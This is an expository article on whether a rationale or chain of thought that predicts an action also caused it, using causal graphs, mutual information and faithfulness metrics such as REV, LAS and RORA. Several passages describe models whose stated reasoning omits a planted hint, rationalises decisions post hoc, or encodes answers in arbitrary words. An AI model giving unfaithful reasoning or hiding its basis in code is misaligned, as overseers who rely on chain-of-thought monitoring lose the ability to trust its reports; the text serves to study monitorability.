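# Can a rationale carry information about an action without having caused it?

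## Rationales, actions and three ways they can be related

A rationale is a text that a person, a robot or a computer program offers as the reason for an action. When a self-driving car brakes and its dashboard screen shows "pedestrian ahead", the braking is the action and the words are the rationale. The text may come before, during or after the action. A diagnosis, a label or an answer to an exam question also counts as an action.

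A passenger who reads the screen and feels the car slow down will probably believe three things. The first is that someone who saw only the screen could guess what the car was doing. A rationale that improves an observer's prediction of the action in this way is *informative*. The second is that the car would have braked less hard, or not at all, if the text had been different and the road the same. That would make the rationale *causal*. The third is that a pedestrian made the car brake. A rationale that names what produced the action is *accurate*, even if the text itself had no effect.

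None of these follows from another. In the cases below, small changes to the car make one hold without another. The planner is the part of the software that chooses speed and path.

| How the car works | Informative | Causal | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera software detects a pedestrian and sends one signal to the brakes and another to the screen | yes | no | yes |
| The car brakes for the painted stripes of a crossing, and the screen shows "pedestrian ahead" whenever the camera picks up stripes | yes | no | no |
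| The camera software mistakes a shadow for a person and writes "pedestrian ahead"; the planner reads the text and brakes | yes | yes | no |
| The software writes "wet road" on every trip, and the planner reads this and keeps the speed down, today on a dry road | no | yes | no |
| The screen always shows "speed set by sensors and software", and no part of the car reads the screen | no | no | yes |
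| The camera software detects a pedestrian and writes "pedestrian ahead"; the planner reads the text and brakes | yes | yes | yes |

Whether a rationale is informative also depends on the reader. A passenger with a clear view of the road may learn nothing from the screen, while an engineer who has only the log of screen texts may learn a lot. The shadow case is also ambiguous, because the two words on the screen could describe the road or report what the software detected. They are wrong as a description of the road but right as a report of what the software detected, because the false detection did make the car brake.

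### Chains of thought and models that move things

Much of the research on rationales now concerns language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how a text is likely to continue. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on all the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process. Most leading models are transformers, a type of neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their "attention" mechanism as helping the network focus on the most relevant parts of its input.

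A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The model works from everything already written, including its own reasoning, so an early step can change what comes later. Researchers developed chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 to get more correct answers, but *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) points out that the technique's most important use may be to explain what the model does, since safety monitoring and auditing both assume that the stated reasoning reflects the actual process.

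In *Position* (2026), the procedure has two steps. The model first draws a chain of thought R from P(R | X), the probability of each possible chain of thought given the prompt X. It then draws an answer A from P(A | X, R), the probability of each answer given both the prompt and the chain of thought. Because the second step also depends on X, the model can still take its answer straight from the prompt. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) describe a case where someone adds a misleading hint to the prompt and the answer changes to match it, but the chain of thought stays nearly the same and never acknowledges the hint.

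A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, and often a written instruction, and outputs movements. Some of these models write reasoning text first. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) study a driving system whose reasoning text has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification for the move, and a coarse decision such as "lane keeping" or "turn right". The system then outputs a series of waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at the movement, and reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

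### Causal graphs and interventions

Whether a text had an effect is a question about causes, and researchers often put such questions in the form of a causal graph. The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. "Direct" is relative to the variables in the graph, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, since adding another variable may reveal a step in between. A route that follows the arrows from one node to another is a directed path. For the car, three graphs matter:

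- road → text → brakes. The text is a mediator, a variable through which the road affects the brakes.
- text ← road → brakes. The road is a common cause of the text and the braking, and the text does nothing to the brakes.
- road → text → brakes, with a further arrow from road to brakes. That further arrow is a bypass path, a route from the input to the action that does not run through the text.

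A language model with a chain of thought can have the third layout, with the prompt in place of the road. How much information each route carries depends on what the model has learned.

The arrows get their meaning from interventions. To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, while everything else works as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas grill. The knob controls the gas level, the gas level and the igniter control the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. With the gas connected, the knob on high and the igniter pressed, the meat comes out well done. Suppose someone sets the flame to low by some other means (the entry suggests kerosene and a match). The meat comes out rare, but the knob stays on high and the gas level is unchanged, because the intervention affects what the flame causes,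 not what normally causes the flame. On the graph, the intervention amounts to "breaking the arrows" that point into the flame.

An onlooker who sees a low flame can infer that somebody probably turned the knob down, but someone who has just set the flame by hand cannot infer that.

The notation do(R = r) marks this difference. P(A | R = r) is the probability of action A among the cases where the rationale happened to be r. P(A | do(R = r)) is the probability of A when someone sets the rationale to r without changing anything that came before it. A rationale is causal if, for a fixed input x, P(A | X = x, do(R = r)) changes with r. The do-calculus is a set of rules for working out probabilities under intervention from ordinary ones, but it requires at least a partial causal model, as Hitchcock (2018) notes in *Supplement to Causal Models*.

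Foutter and colleagues define the strict form of faithfulness for a driving model through interventions of this sort. If someone overwrites the decision "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, and the camera image must not be able to restore the original plan through any remaining channel. They also discuss a car that changes lanes because a fallen tree blocks its own. For the reasoning to be faithful, they write, the car should continue straight once the tree is gone. They treat edited scenes like this as a direct test of causality, but this edit tests whether the tree caused the lane change, not whether the text did. A car whose text had no influence on its actions could still pass, as long as it changed lanes because of the tree. Removing the tree therefore helps check whether the rationale is accurate, but checking whether the rationale caused the action calls for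 an intervention on the text, such as overwriting it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A trustworthy explanation is usually called *faithful*. Work from 2026 still starts from the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The distinction was not new in 2020, but Jacovi and Goldberg objected that researchers kept conflating the two, which they thought was dangerous. For example, a judge might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believe that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may then be the worst kind.

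They also invented a system to show that a useful explanation can be unfaithful. It supposedly highlights the words of a text that mattered to the model's output, but it actually highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task. The highlights therefore carry information about whether the output is correct, even though they are inaccurate about which words led to it.

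The opposite failure is also possible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one component turns a network's internal activity into text and a second reconstructs the activity from that text. The text could be a code that the second component decodes perfectly but no human can read.

Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and asked the field for a standard that comes in degrees. They listed the assumptions behind the tests then in use, but did not formally define faithfulness. One assumption was that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The braking cars make that doubtful, because a car that reads its own screen and a car that sends one signal to both screen and brakes can stop at exactly the same moments. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds a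 difficulty particular to language models, which can give different outputs and explanations when run twice on the same input.

### Definitions that disagree

Six years later, there is still no agreed definition of faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight existing criteria in a common mathematical form. They cover explanations that score or select parts of the input, and they call the selected parts a "rationale", which is a narrower use of the word than the one here. Some criteria test whether the scores match the changes in the model's output when someone alters the input. Others test whether disturbing the selected parts changes the output, or whether those parts are enough to support it by themselves.

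These criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a toy model that has four input features and an output score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An explanation that assigns the features exactly those numbers gets a perfect result on the criterion that compares an explanation's numbers with the changes in output. The same explanation comes last of three candidates on two other criteria, one of which deletes an explanation's top two features while the other deletes all the rest. Those two criteria disagree about which candidate is best.

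Shanklin and colleagues attribute this to the faithfulness requirement itself, not to sloppy measurement. They argue that a single requirement leaves too much open, because an explanation does not specify what it claims. Highlighted words can mean that the output depends on those words, or that those words would have been enough to produce it. The example of the shadow and the screen has the same problem. Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing the interpretation based on how the explanation will be used. When a lender has to tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons, for instance, they argue that the setting favours a comparison with applicants close to the approval threshold.

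The disagreement seems to go deeper for written reasoning, because definitions differ on what kind of fact makes a text faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs, so its standard is a form of informativeness. GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, failed this standard in one moral dilemma. It chose to let a vehicle hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

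In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) use a causal standard for faithfulness. Substituting different reasoning must change the reasoning or answer that follows, and the output must also keep to one position throughout or explain any change. By that definition, 49.7% of the outputs they tested, from twelve open models, were unfaithful, mostly because the position shifted without explanation.

A third approach plants a hint in the prompt and checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. This tests the chain of thought's accuracy about one known factor, but the result still depends heavily on how the check is done. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. They rated 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the cases as faithful. The simplest looked for a mention of the hint,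 and the strictest checked whether the hint served as a reason. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models under one classifier and seventh under another.

Jia and colleagues set three conditions that they treat as logically independent: the chain of thought must determine the answer, it must absorb whatever in the prompt bears on the answer, and changing it must change the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares tests that edit the written reasoning with tests that make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step, and finds the two kinds of faithfulness related but asymmetric. A model that one of these papers calls faithful may therefore have passed a test that another would not accept as evidence.

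People who oversee such systems often have little more than a record of what a system wrote and what it did. From that record they can work out how well the text predicts the action. If it predicts the action very well, must the text have helped to cause the action, or at least have identified what did? If neither is required, what can an overseer still conclude from the match?

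## Why shared information does not establish a cause

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If an action A can take several values a, each with probability P(a), its entropy is

H(A) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

A car that brakes on half of all occasions has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin. One that brakes 82% of the time has about 0.68 bits, and one that always brakes has none. The conditional entropy H(A | R) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once an observer has read the rationale R. Mutual information is the difference:

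I(R; A) = H(A) − H(A | R)

Suppose a car brakes half the time, and the text on its screen matches what it does 82% of the time, whichever text appears. An observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and has 0.68 bits left after reading the text, so the text carries about 0.32 bits of information about the braking.

Mutual information is symmetric. H(R) − H(R | A) always equals H(A) − H(A | R), so an observer learns as much about the text from the braking as about the braking from the text. Calculating it requires only the joint distribution P(R, A), which is how often each text occurs together with each action.

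### The argument and the common cause principle

The argument that a high number does not establish a cause has three premises:

1. Whether and how far a rationale is informative depends only on the joint distribution of rationale and action.
2. At least four arrangements can produce the same joint distribution. The rationale may influence the action, the action may influence the rationale, or something else may influence both. It is also possible that neither influences the other and that someone shows only the pairs that happen to agree.
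3. Changing the rationale from outside changes the action in the first arrangement but not in the other three.

If these three premises are true, no calculation from the joint distribution can establish that the rationale helped to cause the action. The first and third follow from the definitions, so the argument depends mainly on the second.

Three of the four arrangements come from a principle that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach put forward in *The Direction of Time*, a book published in 1956, after his death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains, it applies when two events A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) > P(A)P(B). Then A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. In the third case, C has to "screen off" A from B. This means that once someone knows whether C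 happened, learning about A no longer helps to predict B:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) P(B | C), and the same when C is absent.

The usual example is a barometer. Storms often follow a drop in the mercury, so a good barometer is highly informative about them, but it doesn't affect the weather. A drop in atmospheric pressure causes both the storm and the fall in the mercury. If the pressure drops and a faulty barometer fails to register it, a storm is just as likely, and pushing the mercury down wouldn't start one.

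Reichenbach also imagined a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. In the entry's numerical version, the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on others. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if the illnesses were independent. But on a night when both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 88%, so the principle supports a conclusion about the general pattern and not about any single night. Similarly, even if a long record showed that the road usually causes both the text and the braking, something else might have made the car brake this morning.

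Philosophers have proposed counterexamples to the principle. In one, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so years with high water tend to be years with expensive bread, although neither causes the other and they seem to have no common cause. One reply is that measurements from successive years aren't independent samples, so the match doesn't show a real correlation between probabilities. The argument about rationales holds either way, because it depends only on the other arrangements being possible, and any beyond the four would strengthen it.

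The fourth arrangement, selection, involves a common effect of two variables rather than a common cause. Causal modellers call this effect a collider. Looking only at cases where the collider has a particular value can make the two variables dependent even if they were independent before. Whether a text and an action are logged as a pair can be a collider, if both influence it.

### Two braking cars

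Different mechanisms can produce the same joint distribution, as an example with two cars shows. Each car encounters an obstacle O on the road half the time.

In car 1, the screen and the brakes each get their own signal about the road. Each matches the road 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The screen and the brakes therefore agree 82% of the time, because both are right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). In car 2, the screen's text matches the road 90% of the time, and the brakes follow the text 82% of the time and have no other information about the road.

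A log of texts and braking looks the same in both cases. The text is "obstacle" and the car brakes on 41% of occasions, the text is "clear" and the car doesn't brake on another 41%, and each of the two kinds of mismatch occurs on 9%.

| | Car 1: separate signals | Car 2: brakes follow the text |
|---|---|---|
| Text and braking agree | 82% | 82% |
| I(R; A) | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| I(R; A \| O) | 0 | 0.12 bits |
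| I(O; A \| R) | 0.21 bits | 0 |
| Car brakes if someone sets the text to "obstacle" | 50% | 82% |
| Car brakes if someone sets the text to "clear" | 50% | 18% |

The third row is the conditional mutual information, the average information that the text gives about the braking to someone who already knows whether there is an obstacle:

I(R; A | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | R, O)

In car 1, the text adds no information about braking once we know whether there is an obstacle. In car 2, the car brakes for an obstacle 75.6% of the time (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18), which leaves 0.80 bits of uncertainty about whether it will brake. Reading the text reduces that uncertainty to 0.68 bits, so the text adds about 0.12 bits of information.

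The fourth row reverses the test and shows whether the road still helps to predict the braking once the observer knows the text. Jia and colleagues use the same quantity, with the prompt in place of the road, to test whether a chain of thought meets their second condition, which requires a value near zero. They also note that a chain of thought can be correlated with the answer without causing it, as happens with the text and the braking in car 1.

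The other two arrangements can produce the same log. A program could watch the brakes and write a matching text 82% of the time. Or the text and the brakes could each follow the toss of a separate fair coin. If the logging software then kept every matching pair but only 22% of the mismatches, 82% of the logged pairs would match.

Agreement between the text and the brakes is stronger evidence about the road in car 1, where the text has no effect on the braking. If the text is "obstacle" and the car brakes, the probability that there is an obstacle is about 99% in car 1 and 90% in car 2. The braking in car 1 is separate evidence of an obstacle, but in car 2 it adds no evidence beyond the text because the text determines it.

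Adding the road to the log distinguishes the two cars, but this also relies on background knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, three graphs imply that a middle variable screens off the outer two from each other: a chain in either direction, and a common cause. The zero for car 1 would therefore also fit a case where the text produced the obstacle and the obstacle produced the braking. An engineer rejects that explanation because she knows screen texts don't put obstacles on roads, not because of any number in the log.

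### Does it matter that the text comes first?

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the finished answer can't have influenced it. This rules out one of the four arrangements, but not a common cause. In the barometer example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, the mercury falls shortly before the storm, and both have a common cause.

With a language model, the common cause could be an answer that the network has effectively computed before it writes any reasoning. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, found a pattern like this in GPT-4. On addition problems, replacing the model's written reasoning with random reasoning lowered accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.4%, while suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt lowered it to 82.6%. Fu and colleagues classify this as a common-cause structure, in which the chain of thought explains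 a belief that the model already has.

On multiplication, however, random reasoning cut the same model's accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0%. The reasoning came before the answer in both tasks, but the answers depended heavily on it only in multiplication. The addition result is also limited, because a model that ignores nonsense might still follow a plausible argument for a wrong sum.

### When conditional information does show an effect

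There is an important exception to the argument, and it covers the ordinary way in which a language model produces a chain of thought and then an answer. It requires three things:

- The model finishes the rationale before it produces any part of the action.
- The random choices behind the action are independent of those behind the rationale.
- The observer conditions on the whole input X, meaning everything that could influence both.

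Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe text generation in a way that fits the second condition. The sampler, which picks each token, uses random noise that is independent of the noise at every other step. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, apply the same account to agents, whose actions are also strings of tokens.

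Let U be all the noise that goes into the rationale and V all the noise that goes into the action. Then

R = f(X, U) and A = g(X, R, V)

where f and g stand for what the model does with its inputs. Now take a particular input x and a rationale r that the model sometimes writes in response to it. The probability of action a among those cases is

P(A = a | R = r, X = x) = P(g(x, r, V) = a | f(x, U) = r, X = x)

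The condition on the right restricts U and X, but V is independent of both, so the condition makes no difference and the probability is simply P(g(x, r, V) = a). An intervention that sets the rationale to r bypasses f and leaves g and V alone, so it gives P(g(x, r, V) = a) as well. Therefore

P(A = a | do(R = r), X = x) = P(A = a | R = r, X = x)

If I(R; A | X) is greater than zero, the probability of the action varies with the rationale for some inputs. By the equation, the rationale causes that variation. Someone who can sample a model many times on the same complete input can therefore find out that the text affects the action without editing it.

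The result covers only rationales that the model has some chance of writing. It also does not show how much of the input's influence on the action passes through the rationale.

Shared information also does not settle what would have happened on one particular occasion. Chatzi and colleagues note that samplers with identical token probabilities can differ in which token they would have picked after an edit, so the answer depends on further assumptions. They choose a sampler that adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total, and they reuse the same random numbers after the edit. In their illustration, a model gives blue as its favourite colour and mentions the sea. When "purple" replaces "blue" and the random numbers stay the same, it mentions lavender. Pona and colleagues object that reusing the random numbers can preserve the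 wrong thing. If an agent in a game picks option 2, hiding from a bear, the method makes option 2 more likely in another scene where option 2 means facing a lion.

Shared information also does not show what in the text affects the action. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use I(R; A | X) as a training reward in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They note that it can be positive when the chain of thought is a post-hoc explanation of the output or contains excerpts of it. That seems to conflict with the derivation, because a post-hoc explanation isn't supposed to affect the output.

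A rationale can carry information about an action even if the reason it gives did not cause the action. Suppose someone asks a model to pick a number, and it writes "I'll take 7, because it is prime" and then answers 7. The model made the random choice while writing the rationale, then copied it into the answer. Changing the 7 in the rationale to 11 would change the answer, so the text has an effect, but deleting "because it is prime" might change nothing. Positive conditional information shows that something in the text affects the action, but that may be an early statement of the answer rather than a reason for it.

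### Where the derivation fails

Real records often break one of the conditions:

- The observer pools different inputs. Across a thousand exam questions, reasoning and answers will match partly because both depend on the question. In car 1, pooling occasions with and without an obstacle turns zero bits into 0.32.
- The observer sees less than the model does. Suppose the log for car 1 has a field for obstacles that is right 90% of the time, with errors of its own. Conditioning on that field leaves about 0.09 bits between text and braking, although the text still does nothing. For a language model, the missing part could be an earlier conversation, hidden instructions, or private reasoning that the displayed rationale only summarises.
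- The system writes the text after the action. The text can then depend on the action, which the equation for R does not allow.
- The rationale and the action share noise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of an example by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, a factory process makes a chemical with probability 0.8 each time it runs, and releases a pollutant whenever it makes the chemical. Starting the process is a common cause of both, but it doesn't screen them off: they occur together 80% of the time, not the 64% that independence would give.
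- Someone selects the outputs. A program might generate several responses and keep the one where the reasoning and the answer fit best, or a researcher might analyse only some of the responses.

Shared noise can mislead even an engineer who has a perfect record of the road. Suppose a third car has a single detector that is right about obstacles 90% of the time. The screen shows exactly what the detector reports, and the brakes follow the detector 82% of the time without reading the screen. The log of obstacles, texts and braking is then identical to the log of car 2, including the 0.12 bits of conditional information, but overwriting the text in this car has no effect on the brakes. The text and the braking remain correlated even when the engineer knows whether there was an obstacle, because the detector's mistakes affect both. To remove that correlation, the engineer would need to account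 for the detector's output, or for the complete camera image if the image determines that output.

Selection can distort experiments as well as records. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) gave models arithmetic tasks, intervened on the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed as it should. Some published evaluations include only questions that the model originally answered correctly. This restriction raised the share of appropriate changes by 7.4 percentage points on 1,000 tasks with GLM-5.3, and it raised the share for all four model deployments they tested.

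The gap equals the covariance between answering correctly and changing appropriately, divided by the share of correct answers, so it is zero if these two outcomes are uncorrelated. Task difficulty is one plausible source of the gap, because easy tasks could make both outcomes more likely. Differences in the number of arithmetic operations accounted for 42.8% of the GLM-5.3 gap, and the rest remains unexplained. Pan and Pan recommend including wrong answers too when researchers can check an intervention's effect on every task.

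### No information despite an effect

A rationale can also cause an action without adding any information about it beyond what the input provides. If a language model always picks the most probable token, it writes the same rationale every time it gets the same input, so reading the rationale tells someone who knows the input nothing more about the action. I(R; A | X) can't exceed H(R | X), which measures how much the rationale varies for a given input, and here both are zero. This holds even if the model copies its action from the rationale, so that overwriting the rationale would change the action every time.

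*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in robotics, where the text is an instruction rather than a rationale. In many training sets, the scene almost determines the instruction. If there is a cabinet, for example, the instruction is to open it. The instruction can therefore carry almost no information about the movement beyond what the scene provides.

To see what this does to test results, they trained a model on images alone. On three of the four task sets in one benchmark, each scene went with a single task, and this model succeeded 86.0% to 99.6% of the time, compared with 92.0% to 98.8% for a model that also received instructions. On the fourth set, where the same scene could call for different tasks, the image-only model succeeded 9.8% of the time and the model with instructions 97.4%. High success on the first three sets is therefore weak evidence that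 a robot is following its instructions. In those sets, the instructions add no information about the robot's actions once the scene is known, but this is equally weak evidence that the robot is ignoring them.

The absence of a statistical link implies the absence of a causal link only under an extra assumption. Causal modellers call this assumption the Faithfulness Condition, but it is unrelated to whether an explanation is faithful.

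### Rationales rewritten to fit the action

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) combined selection with writing the text after the action in an experiment on groups of AI agents. Most of their experiments used groups of twelve agents, all running the same language model, that had to escalate or dismiss a security alert. In some runs, the researchers replaced several agents with adversaries that always chose to dismiss. The remaining agents, which the researchers call honest, wrote an answer and then a one-sentence reason.

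Software drew the action at random, using an adjusted version of the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers, so the model's written answer did not decide the action. The action could therefore contradict the rationale the model had just written. This happened in 27.2% of the 92,874 honest decisions in the condition where agents could read each other's rationales. The software then discarded the rationale and prompted the model for a new one to match the action. The partner received a replacement rationale in 11.0% of honest decisions, no rationale in 16.2%, and the original in the remaining 73% or so.

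None of these texts influenced the action it accompanied. The original reasons came after the written answer, and the draw used only the probabilities at the point where that answer began. The replacements came after the draw. A partner could still infer the action from the rationale, because the software passed on only texts that fitted the action.

Conditioning on the full prompt would not have revealed this. When Magistrali and Shani calibrated one version of the system, identical prompts produced identical texts, so for a given prompt, the original text carried no information about which action the separate draw would produce. The information appeared when the software discarded the texts that didn't fit the action and replaced some of them. An observer who saw only the final pairs and assumed the reasoning came first would find positive conditional information and wrongly conclude that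 the rationales had influenced the decisions.

Magistrali and Shani report these rates and describe the replacements as post hoc justifications. The rationales may still have affected what other agents did later. In one scenario, three adversaries argued for dismissing the alert. Their attack raised the honest agents' average probability of dismissing it by 0.211 when honest rationales were hidden, but lowered it by 0.021 when agents could read those rationales.

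## Measuring how well a rationale predicts an action

### Information that a reader can use

Mutual information does not depend on who is reading. If a fixed code replaces each different rationale with its own scrambled string, the mutual information between rationale and action stays the same, although an ordinary reader can no longer learn anything from the text. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced a measure that depends on the reader, called V-information. V stands for a predictive family, the limited set of predictors that the reader can use, such as every neural network of a certain design.

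A predictor f in V reads a rationale r and gives each action a a probability f[r](a). The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve:

H_V(A | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[r](a)

H_V(A) is the same quantity for predictors that don't see the rationale. The V-information from rationale to action is the difference:

I_V(R → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | R)

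V-information equals mutual information if V contains all possible functions. With a smaller V, decrypting a text increases the information that V can use, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out, but no processing can increase the text's mutual information with the action. V-information is also asymmetric, because guessing an action from a text may be easier than guessing the text from the action.

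The conditional version measures what the rationale adds for a reader who already has some other information B:

I_V(R → A | B) = H_V(A | B) − H_V(A | R, B)

Conditional V-information can be positive even when the text has no effect on the action, because the reader may be unable to use all the information in the input. So it can't show that a text affects an action, even under the three conditions that let the similar conditional mutual information do so. Suppose that in car 1, where the screen and the brakes get separate signals, the camera image fully determines both signals. The text has no effect on the braking, and I(R; A | X) is zero. Suppose also that the reader can only measure the image's average brightness, which is unrelated to what the screen shows or what the car does. This reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about the braking after seeing the image, and 0.68 bits after seeing the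 image and the text. The conditional V-information is 0.32 bits, all of it because the reader can't extract the information about the braking from the image.

V-information therefore measures how useful a rationale is to a particular kind of reader, which is often what matters in practice. A person who can't work out the model's answer from the prompt may still learn a lot from a rationale that adds no mutual information once the prompt is known.

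### Comparing a rationale with a vacuous one

Early attempts to score free-text rationales measured how much more accurately a second model could predict an answer when it also read the rationale. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) objected that this method gives high scores to rationales that explain nothing. In one of their examples, the question is where to keep personal mushrooms fresh, and the answer is "refrigerator". They call the sentence "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" a vacuous rationale, because it makes the answer easy to guess but gives no reason for it.

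REV uses a vacuous rationale b, made by combining the question and the answer into a statement, as the baseline. It then measures how much the real rationale r adds:

REV(x, a, r) = log g[r, b](a) − log g′[b](a)

Chen and colleagues trained two language models, g to predict the answer from the rationale together with the vacuous statement, and g′ to predict it from the vacuous statement alone. If g′ gives the answer a probability of 0.5 and g gives it 0.8, the score is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. The score is zero if adding the rationale leaves the answer's probability unchanged, and negative if it lowers it. A rationale for a wrong answer can still score well if it supports that answer with information the vacuous statement lacks.

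Because b already contains the answer, a good enough g′ will give that answer a probability close to 1, leaving almost nothing for even an excellent rationale to add. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) raised this objection, and its experiments show that the problem matters in practice.

### Leakage

A rationale leaks when it predicts the action by restating or encoding it, without giving a reason. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. One option is "exhaustion", and a model's explanation reads "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A reader who has never seen the question could pick the right option from that sentence.

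Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a system's behaviour with the help of an explanation. Hase and colleagues wanted to measure it without rewarding leaks, so they trained a small language model, T5, as the observer, or simulator. They labelled an explanation as leaking if the simulator could guess the answer from the explanation alone. For leaking and non-leaking explanations separately, they computed the simulator's accuracy with the input and the explanation, minus its accuracy with the input alone. The leakage-adjusted score is the plain average of the two results:

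LAS = ½ (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and the simulator gets 60% of answers right from the input alone in both the leaking and non-leaking groups. With explanations, it gets 95% right in the leaking group and 55% in the non-leaking group. Accuracy rises by 31 percentage points overall, but the LAS score is 15, because LAS gives the ten non-leaking explanations the same total weight as the ninety leaking ones.

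By this test, about 85% of human explanations leaked in one dataset and 97% in another. Hase and colleagues stress that a leak does not make an explanation bad. An explanation can also leak without restating the action. "The light ahead is red" would let most readers guess that a car is stopping, just as "I am stopping" would, but only the first gives a reason.

Jiang and colleagues tried to remove the leak from the text rather than sort the texts into groups. Their target is the information left in the rationale once the leaking part R_L is gone:

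S(R) = I_V(R without R_L → A | X)

Reasons and restatements are usually too entangled to separate cleanly, so RORA approximates the separation in three steps. First, a very simple classifier predicts the answer from the rationale alone. It can't follow an argument, so the words it relies on probably reveal the answer directly. Another model then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, while the correct answer stays the same. Finally, Jiang and colleagues train an evaluator on all the versions and penalise it for relying on whatever differs between them.

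The tests used yes-or-no questions, including whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written rationale for that question is that Chuck Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. A good measure should score this rationale about the same with or without "The answer is True" appended, and should score both versions higher than a text that only states the answer.

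| Measure | Facts | Facts plus answer | Question restated as a statement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional V-information, unadjusted | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

The metrics use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a row. REV gives its highest score to the bare answer. LAS is undefined in two columns because every rationale in them leaks, which leaves the non-leaking group empty. Only RORA produces the intended order. It also ranked rationales from four language models in the same order as human raters, with GPT-4 first, whereas REV ranked the model they liked least first.

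However, these rationales accompanied question-answer pairs from a dataset, so they did not explain a decision made by the model that wrote them. RORA can show that a text contains a useful argument for an answer, but not how any system reached that answer.

### Rationales made of selected words

Some systems select a few words of the input as the rationale instead of writing one. In one design, a selector reads the whole text and picks some words S, and a predictor sees only those words and outputs the answer. The training objective is to maximize I(S; Y), the mutual information between the selected words and the correct label Y, with a limit on how many words the selector can pick.

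This goal allows a form of leakage that is harder to spot than a restated answer. In a set of film reviews, half of them positive, the selector could classify each review from its full text, then select "the" if the review is positive and "a" if it is negative. The predictor would learn this code. The selected word would carry 1 bit of information about the label, the maximum possible, and would also cause the predictor's answer. But the selector would already have made the decision, and neither word would show what it was based on.

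Even without a code, the most informative words may not reflect the reasons for the label. Suppose that guessing a review is positive if it mentions a film festival, and negative otherwise, is right 95% of the time in the training set, while making the same guess from strong praise is right 80% of the time. If correct guesses are equally common among positive and negative reviews, the festival mention gives 0.71 bits of information about the label and the praise gives 0.28 bits. A selector with room for only one will choose the festival mention, even though the critics liked the films for other reasons.

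Sufficiency, a common check on selected words, compares the model's probability for a label given the full text with its probability given only the selected words. A difference of zero means the selected words are enough by themselves. The code above would pass this check with the predictor that learned it, but a separate classifier trained on ordinary reviews would get almost no information from "the".

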